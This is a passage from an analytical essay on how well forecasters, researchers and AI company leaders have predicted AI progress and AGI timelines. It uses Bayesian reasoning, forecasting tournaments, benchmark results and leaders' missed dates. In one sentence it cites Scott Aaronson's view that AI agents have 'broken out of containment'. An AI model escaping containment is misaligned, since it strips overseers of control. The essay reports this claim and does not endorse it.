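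A colleague who was thinking of the occupations question can more easily keep her date. If she expected machines to take over the last job in 2116, she already expected the mathematics to come decades earlier. Two researchers can therefore be equally surprised by the same result but should revise their dates by very different amounts.

### What the superforecasters missed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They finished on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

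By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on the AI questions, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
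| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these four outcomes favors the experts by a Bayes factor of between 2 and 4. The outcomes aren't independent, because they all reflect the same few years of rapid progress in language models. The combined evidence for the experts is therefore much weaker than the factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying the four together.

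The experts also owe some of their advantage on AI to optimism. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic about both AI and hydrogen, but more accurate only about AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

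The teams' written arguments help explain why the superforecasters were slow. Hadshar quotes one team as saying that members with later dates were taking a long view, because about 75 years of AI research had produced many optimistic predictions that failed to allow for obstacles. Learning from those missed predictions seems to have made these members' own forecasts too late. Others argued that deep learning was a dead end and that AGI would need something better. One team did warn that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress.

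The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. To count, an AI would have to pass the tests in Metaculus's strong question, with an Atari game in place of the model car. As with the AI Impacts surveys, the forecasts depended heavily on the wording. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. A questionnaire they answered over the next few months defined AGI as AI that could replace human labor cheaply and fully, or transform society as profoundly. They gave that only a 13% chance by 2070, though more of them answered this question than the one about Bostrom.

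### Asking the same people again

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel that August and later compared its early forecasts, and his own, with what happened.

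| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

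Todd's programming forecast was too low, but it was well above the average for every group, so most people missed by even more. He says the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly.

He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the old, slower one. Second, he misread low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward. He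 also says he may have overestimated AI company revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

The rest of the panel also moved in the right direction, but not far. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been slower before, moved about twice as far as the experts, as they should have.

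These are changes in the same people's views, which the AI Impacts surveys can't measure. But the question was about AI's effect on society, and a person can reasonably expect AI to become capable sooner without expecting society to change much faster. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of May to September 2026, so its small change doesn't reflect any reaction to them.

The same survey asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as an AI on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century,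 the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, their date had been 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and many of the people were different, so the dates are not directly comparable across the two exercises. Still, the reversal suggests that superforecasters shortened their timelines more than experts did, from a later starting point.

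One forecast suggests that the experts haven't corrected enough. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, and told the panelists that the current record was an hour and a half. Reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings, which would happen around September 2027 at the old rate of one every seven months, or early in 2027 at the newer rate of one every four months. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

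Todd had placed his forecasts between the two trends, but the median expert's date is later than either trend implies. Some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. If so, they should say what will cause it and when we will see it, just as someone who predicted AGI by 2027 should explain what held it up.

### When benchmarks count as evidence about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores can keep a late AGI date by arguing that the scores are weak evidence about AGI. They may be right, but the argument is convenient if they first make it after seeing the scores.

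Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the forecasts of 421 people who predicted AI's progress during 2025. The group wasn't typical, since most came through the X account and newsletter of an organization called AI Digest, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They forecast several benchmarks well. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, though they were too high on one coding test and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. They did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

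People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, which means many forecasters treated benchmark scores and AGI dates as connected. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

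Ege Erdil had argued publicly that AGI was decades away. Epoch AI cites his disagreement with Eli Lifland to show that people can have very different timelines without expecting different benchmark scores, because they may disagree about how much the scores reveal. This contrast was on record in the first half of 2025, when Lifland's median was still around 2031. Erdil had therefore separated the two questions a year before the mathematical breakthroughs, and didn't invent the distinction to explain them away.

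Whether such a position is rational depends on what a person believed before the result. Suppose two researchers each see a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path, with a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and an 80% chance that it is on a slow path, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by then. Both therefore put the overall chance at 20%. The first researcher believes that AI is ten times as likely to solve a famous mathematical problem in 2026 on the fast path as on the slow one. If AI solves it that year, Bayes' rule raises her forecast to 46%. The second thinks this success is equally likely on both paths, so his forecast stays at 20%.

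Neither researcher has made a mistake. But if the second used to cite AI's weakness at mathematics as a reason to expect AGI late, conservation of expected evidence requires him to move his date earlier now that AI has succeeded at it.

The LEAP experts have a better defense here than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The following spring the panel's answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. So the panel already expected the mathematics to come before AGI when AI solved the problem. Because the mathematics came sooner than the panel expected, it should still move its AGI date somewhat earlier, but it doesn't have to conclude that AGI is almost here. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them had put the chance of a solution by 2040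 below 30%, and their next answers would be the most worth reading.

AI's success in forecasting is harder for doubters to dismiss than its success in mathematics, which suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers. Forecasting requires judgment about messy events, and Alexander reported that AI now rivals the best humans at it. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had warned against reading too much into such tests. The company, which employs superforecasters, thinks people and AI forecast best together. Its caution is reasonable, since doing a whole job takes much more than answering short questions well.

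Someone who sets benchmarks aside needs to say what he would count instead. A natural choice is how useful AI is in the economy, where the record is mixed. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than even the unusually bullish AI Digest forecasters expected. But Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters predicted. Someone who expects AGI late can fairly cite the lack of large effects on GDP and employment if he also accepts the revenue growth as evidence against his view.

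Erdil may have done something like this. In his November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave a roughly 20% chance of an explosion in AI capabilities before 2029. That is high for someone who had argued that AGI was decades away, and it suggests that his timeline has shortened. But he may always have allowed for a small chance of very rapid progress. To tell which, we would need the probability he gave to the same claim in 2025.

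## Dates given by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies see new models months before anyone else. They also raise money more easily if investors believe AGI is close. According to Todd, they were the main group to expect too much of AI over the past 18 months, though only by a little. Some of their individual dates look much worse.

### Musk and the end of next year

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that this was earlier than Musk's previous forecasts. No such AI existed by the end of 2025, and Musk named new dates.

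The table lists Elon Musk's main statements. The 2020 statement comes from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive that cites a New York Times interview. The 2017 and September 2026 statements come from Mehta (2026), *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. NDTV reported what he told the World Economic Forum in January 2026.

| When he said it | What AI would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
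| 2017 | Outperform humans at everything | About 2030 to 2040 |
| 2020 | Become "vastly smarter than humans" | Less than five years |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | "Probably" around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, and "no later than next year" |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | The end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | The end of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" |

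Musk separately predicts when AI will overtake all of humanity combined. *Boys Who Cried AI* records that he gave 2029 as the date in March 2024, and 2030 or 2031 in January 2026. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) probably refers to this prediction, since five years would be unusually late for him to predict that AI will overtake a single person.

Musk's predicted date for AGI moved at least five years earlier between 2017 and 2020, and it has moved about two years later since April 2024. Mehta describes a timeline that keeps shrinking, which fits the first period. Gary Marcus, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027, which fits the second.

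It can be rational to keep predicting a date one or two years away. If Ben, the invented forecaster with a constant hazard rate, had given a median of 20 months in April 2024, his forecast would have implied a 37% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of August 2026. If it hadn't, he would then have given a median of 20 months again.

Musk can't fully use this defence, because in January 2026 he also set a limit of "no later than next year", which ruled out 2028. Eight months later he allowed for 2028 in a short post where he gave no reason for the change.

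He could have explained the missed date by saying that his forecast relied on a growth rate that turned out to be much too high. In April 2024 he based the forecast on AI hardware, which he said was growing at least tenfold a year and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. In July 2026 Wiblin put the growth of the world's available computing power at about threefold a year. Over two years, tenfold annual growth produces a hundredfold increase, while threefold growth produces a ninefold one. Others could have checked that explanation and used it to judge his next date.

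Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on the 2024 forecast and again on the August 2026 one, and Musk didn't respond to either offer. The newer forecast is better in that it is easier to test. Nobody knows how to test the older claim that AI would be smarter than any one human. The newer one covers "anything digital", which leaves out physical work, and it would fail if people were still better at a single digital task at the end of 2027.

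### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The date for the 90 percent prediction therefore fell between June and September 2025.

Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, interviewed Amodei that October. Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported the first answer without the second.

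Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. His main measure was merged code, meaning lines that programmers have accepted into a shared codebase. From public statements and private conversations, he estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, with a minority of teams near 90%. If single-use scripts also count, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

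The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the forecast had fared across the industry, and Claude gave Anthropic an F. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). A few months later Anthropic published its own figure for merged code, which Wiblin discusses.

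| Whose code | What counts | When | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Code that goes into production | Late 2025 | 20–25% (Claude's estimate) |
| Everyone's | All code | Late 2025 | About 40% (Claude's estimate) |
| Anthropic's | Merged code | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic's | Anything useful, including scripts run once | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% |
| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged code | October 2025 | About 90% |
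| Boris Cherny's | His own code | January 2026 | 100% |
| Anthropic's | Merged code | Mid-2026 | 80% |

Readers can support different verdicts by choosing different rows of this table. Amodei had been talking about jobs when he made the claim, which suggests he meant economically useful code in general. On that reading, he missed by a long way. He also missed on Greenblatt's narrower reading, but by less.

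Greenblatt also worked out how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six, so Amodei had given the miss about a 35% chance. Greenblatt hadn't published a probability, but he guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which is a Bayes factor of slightly more than 2. If Greenblatt had given the miss an 80% chance, for example, the factor would be 80/35, or about 2.3. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Greenblatt's view 70% and Amodei's 30%.

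Greenblatt expected AI's share to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the prediction, by about June 2026. Anthropic reported 80% around then, so his estimate may also have been slightly early.

He was more concerned by what Amodei said afterwards. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. But they had a simpler reason to think so, since the low end of his range was below the 90% he had predicted. Amodei does badly on the first of the five questions about revisions, whether the person conceded the original claim. He qualified his answer only when Benioff pressed him, and he didn't correct the reports that followed.

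Even an accurate percentage would be weak evidence of how fast AI research is going. Amodei also said that teams had become about ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Employees' own estimates of the gain, given in Anthropic's technical report on the model it released that autumn, were between 20% and 40%. If an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings, an AI that did all the writing instantly would let her finish in 60% of the time, making her only about 1.7 times as fast. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, so its share of the lines can rise much faster than the value of what the team produces.

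### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

The date for Anthropic's larger forecast, the arrival of "powerful AI", is months away. Amodei described such a system in a 2024 essay. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote employee does, and work alone for days or weeks at a time. Millions of copies could run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

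Anthropic has been less clear about how confident it is. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In its formal submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but the blog post announcing the submission used the stronger word "expect". The submission also said flatly that powerful AI would arrive during the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt, again writing for Redwood Research, decided that a fair reading of Anthropic's position was about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and put his own estimate at 6%.

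To make the forecast testable, he specified that such an AI would have to be able to carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all of a company's remote research in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He will count the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. He thought AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

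A July 2027 deadline gives no early warning, so Greenblatt also derived what Anthropic should expect to see along the way if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He did this by compressing the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length.

| Date | Research engineers' speed with AI | Length of task AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | One working day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
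| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the engineering | |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this path requires, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the row for March. AI has done better than he expected but worse than the path requires. Wiblin reported that by July 2026 the best models often completed METR's software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for messier work inside companies, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or about a working day. He had forecast that level for December, while the path to powerful AI called for two-week tasks by June.

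Estimates of the speed-up show a similar pattern, though much less certain. In August Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI doubled engineers' speed, and Anthropic's employees had reported a factor of 4. Both are above the 1.75 that Greenblatt expected by the end of the year and below the 5 that the path required in September. Greenblatt also underestimated revenue. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in July 2026.

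Greenblatt had said in advance that a result like this, with progress faster than he expected but slower than the path, would lead him to shorten his timeline and should probably lead Anthropic to lengthen its own. The same news should bring the two forecasts closer together, as it did for the invented optimist and doubter.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in another essay that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. One year would match the original date, and two years would be a year later. The forecast is reasonable, but he did not compare it to the earlier one. Greenblatt had worried that Anthropic would admit a mistake late instead of revising its forecast during 2026.

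As of December 5, 2026, the forecast can still come true. If it fails, Anthropic can't blame much of the miss on its six-week training delay, which Lifland estimates pushes timelines back by only days. A miss would favor Greenblatt by a Bayes factor of 94/50, or about 1.9. If powerful AI arrives in time, the result will favor Anthropic by a factor of 50/6, or more than 8. Greenblatt risked more of his reputation because he gave the more extreme probability.

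In 2023 Amodei said that AI which seemed like "a generally well-educated human" in conversation might be two or three years away. One critic later treated this as an AGI forecast that had slipped. Another reader correctly replied that talking like an educated person and doing original science are different abilities. Chatbots arguably reached the conversational standard on time.

### Altman's agents, intern and researcher

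In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents "may" start working alongside people that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport took for granted in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the agents hadn't arrived.

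Altman used the words "may" and "first", so almost any outcome would be consistent with his sentence. Only the part about companies' output could really prove false, and through most of 2025 it was not coming true. In October, according to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he compared them to "some powerful alien tool". Over the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700%, which suggests that many companies found the agents worth paying for.

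Agents began to matter in software in the last weeks of the year Altman gave, or shortly after it. They are still much less useful elsewhere. In 2026, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. Most of its initial $18,000 was gone within two months. Most new cafés run by people also fail, but this one gives little evidence that agents materially improve a company's output.

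In October 2025 Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might totally fail to meet them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt wasn't sure whether to treat the later date as a forecast or an ambition. Companies often set goals that they expect to miss, so nobody can judge a goal as a forecast without knowing how likely the company thought it was to succeed.

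OpenAI still deserves credit for naming an intermediate step, which is what Greenblatt had asked of Anthropic. That step, an AI research intern, was due three months ago. Altman's announcement mentioned how much computing power the intern would use but set no task it had to complete. On a loose reading, OpenAI has met the goal, since its researchers said they would typically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. A stricter reading would require the AI to take on a small research project and return some weeks later with a usable result. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish a sample of the projects it gave to its AI and say how many of the results its researchers kept.

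The March 2028 goal no longer looks especially bold, since the AI 2027 forecasters now expect a comparable milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

### One in five, but only slightly early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the accuracy of prominent public predictions. By September 4, 2026, the site had settled five of its eleven predictions. The only one that had come true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk's 2024 forecast, Altman's forecast about agents and Amodei's 90% forecast were the three settled predictions from company leaders, and all count as misses.

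Todd, writing seven weeks later, judged the leaders much more favorably. He wrote that someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Both can be right, because the Ledger checks whether something happened by its deadline and Todd considers how late it was. A leader whose predictions all came true three months late would score zero on the Ledger but look excellent by Todd's standard. Amodei's claim about code shows the difference. AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code at the deadline and 80% at fifteen months, which was still inside Todd's range.

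The Ledger's graded predictions also skew toward short deadlines, because a promise due within a year gets graded within a year. For now, the leaders with settled records are therefore the ones who made the boldest promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in five to ten years, so his prediction is listed as pending and will stay that way for a long time.

The Ledger's grades, like Greenblatt's table, depend on which measure is used. The other prediction it counts as a miss came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger judged this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that his advice about training was wrong, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

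Todd's verdict is less comforting for AGI dates than it sounds, because a leader who is only slightly early about next year's products can be many years early about AGI. A delay from six months to 18 adds only a year, but it triples the wait. Todd offered his rule for short forecasts, and nobody knows whether it holds for long ones. If it did, Anthropic's forecast from March 2025 would point to somewhere between March 2027 and March 2031, and OpenAI's automated researcher could come as late as the beginning of 2033.

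### When builders change the definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For several years, this definition had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring it early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

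OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement several times. In December 2024 the press reported that they had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

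The profit test is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a company has built AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from very good software that nobody would call AGI, or build AGI and lose money on it. The panel was a much better way to judge forecasts, because it took the decision away from the people with the most to gain. Now that the payments no longer depend on AGI, both companies have less reason to argue about what counts as AGI, and the public has lost a ruling that might have settled some bets.

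Altman's own use of the term changed over the same period. In January 2025, in the post about agents, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In August, shortly after releasing GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because people defined it differently. In February 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close, then said he had meant this spiritually, not literally. The next month, Lex Fridman proposed a test for AGI on his podcast, which was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. His guest Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he thought AGI had been achieved. Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last, and said the chance of such agents building Nvidia was zero.

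Musk made the strongest claim, posting on November 22, 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". He also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, according to *Welcome to the Singularity*, a post on the forum Free Republic (srmanuel, 2026). Two months earlier, he had expected AI to be better than people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028. Taken literally, the November post means this happened more than a year early, but it hasn't happened yet. Wiblin noted that in mid-2026 the best model met every requirement in only about 3% of the month-long office projects in a new benchmark. Models have improved since then, but probably not enough to make Musk's claim true.

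Lowering a definition after the fact is goalpost-moving as much as raising one. A sceptic who raises the test after AI passes it avoids admitting that he was wrong. It is arguably worse when a builder lowers the test and claims a correct prediction he hasn't earned, because other people may invest money or write laws based on that claim. Huang is a milder case than Musk because he answered a test that somebody else had set and openly stated its limits.

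Altman has a point that "AGI" means too many things, and replacing it with something more precise improves a forecast. Anthropic did this properly by describing "powerful AI" before giving it a date. Altman's replacement goals have dates too, but not much of a description. But anyone who predicted AGI by a certain year should still say, when that year comes, whether the prediction was right under the original definition, even if he no longer finds the term useful.

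### Incentives and inside knowledge

Marcus thinks Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Other leaders have similar motives. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest around $600 billion in 2026, and that its data centers will need to bring in about the same amount in revenue every year to earn a good return. Investors are unlikely to fund this unless they expect AI to become far more capable. Even leaders who never exaggerate are probably optimists, because people who think AGI is far away seldom start companies to build it.

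These motives make a leader's date weaker evidence. Suppose a chief executive would be 90% likely to announce that AGI is two years away if it was, and 70% likely if it wasn't. His announcement then has a Bayes factor of only about 1.3, so someone who had thought AGI within two years 20% likely should move to 24%. An announcement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. An example would be the same executive saying that AGI was further off than he had believed, which investors wouldn't want to hear.

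Company leaders know things that others don't. METR's report from inside Anthropic surprised even the AI 2027 forecasters. Anthropic had been describing its acceleration for months, but many outsiders had discounted these statements as marketing. People who ignored everything the companies said would have made the same mistake as the superforecasters, whose error over this period was larger than the leaders'.

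Inside knowledge should help leaders most when they describe the current state of their own company. Amodei was doing that when he answered a question about Anthropic's code, and his answer was still misleading. Greenblatt stopped relying on Amodei's offhand remarks but continued to believe specific claims in Anthropic's technical reports, where more people check the wording and a false number is easier to expose. Anthropic later published a figure of 80%, ten points below what Amodei had called "absolutely true" months earlier, which suggests that Greenblatt was right to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

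It is harder to tell whether Altman's most recent change of mind is rational updating or goalpost-moving. In an interview published around the start of September 2026, he said that a year earlier he hadn't thought OpenAI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, and that now "it may happen". He openly compared his new view with his old one, which neither Musk nor Amodei did. But the new view is also convenient for a company that needs investors, and by saying "may" he commits to nothing. If he gave a year and a probability, people could test the prediction and better judge why he changed his mind.

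## Sceptics and the changing tests for AGI

A company can claim success early by lowering the test for AGI. Sceptics are accused of the opposite, making the test harder each time AI passes it. This accusation is older than the term AGI. In *Machines Who Think*, a 1979 history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". This is usually called the AI effect.

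The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an angrier version in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both have now happened, and he recoils from what he calls a "neverending shell game", in which sceptics say that of course AI can do its latest feat, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when AI does some other thing, which it then does the following year.

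Some sceptics do move the goalposts, but the complaint often treats several people as one. If one critic said in 1990 that no machine would become chess champion, and another said in 2010 that no machine would hold a conversation, the test seems to have changed although neither critic changed it. Showing that a sceptic moved the goalposts requires statements from the same person before and after the result.

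### Chess without thought

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made Tesler's line famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the same book, he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking at chess, just as you can fly without flapping your wings.

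Hofstadter was right to revise his view of chess, although the revision looks like a textbook case of the AI effect. A test of intelligence is a stand-in for a capacity that nobody can observe directly. Chess works fairly well as a stand-in among people, because a person who plays brilliantly can usually do much else. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, which no human does, and it could do nothing else. Its success therefore showed that the test was poor.

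How much a passed test should change a sceptic's estimate depends on how likely he thought a narrow system was to pass it. Suppose he gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks a general system would pass his test 90% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time. If the system passes, Bayes' rule raises his 10% to 67%. If he had thought a narrow system would pass half the time, the same result would raise it only to 17%. A sceptic who changes his estimate for narrow systems from 5% to 50% after seeing the result may have learned something about the test, but he should be able to describe how a narrow system could pass it, as anyone could with Deep Blue.

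The sceptic also has to reinterpret earlier failures. When he gave a narrow machine a 5% chance of passing, each failure favoured narrowness by a factor of 9.5. If he raises that chance to 50%, the factor falls to 5. So a sceptic who decides that a test is easy to pass without intelligence should also weaken the conclusions he drew when machines were failing it.

Today's AI is much harder to dismiss as narrow. The same model that passes an exam also writes code and summarizes contracts, so its critics can't object that it does nothing else. They have to say which abilities are missing, and Gary Marcus has done this more carefully than most.

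### Marcus's two lists

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He took AGI to mean intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg told him he was happy with that definition. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus then worked out a list of five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029. If AI managed three, Musk would win. Within a week other people, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, had raised the stake to $500,000, and Musk still hadn't replied. In an article with Wadhwa, Marcus (2022) wrote that AI had to clear at least three of the five before anyone could really say AGI had been achieved.

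On December 30, 2024, Marcus agreed on a longer list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of their bet. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judges whom both men accept will decide the result, which may take months.

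| Task | 2022 list | 2024 list | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Yes | No | Not met |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
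| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
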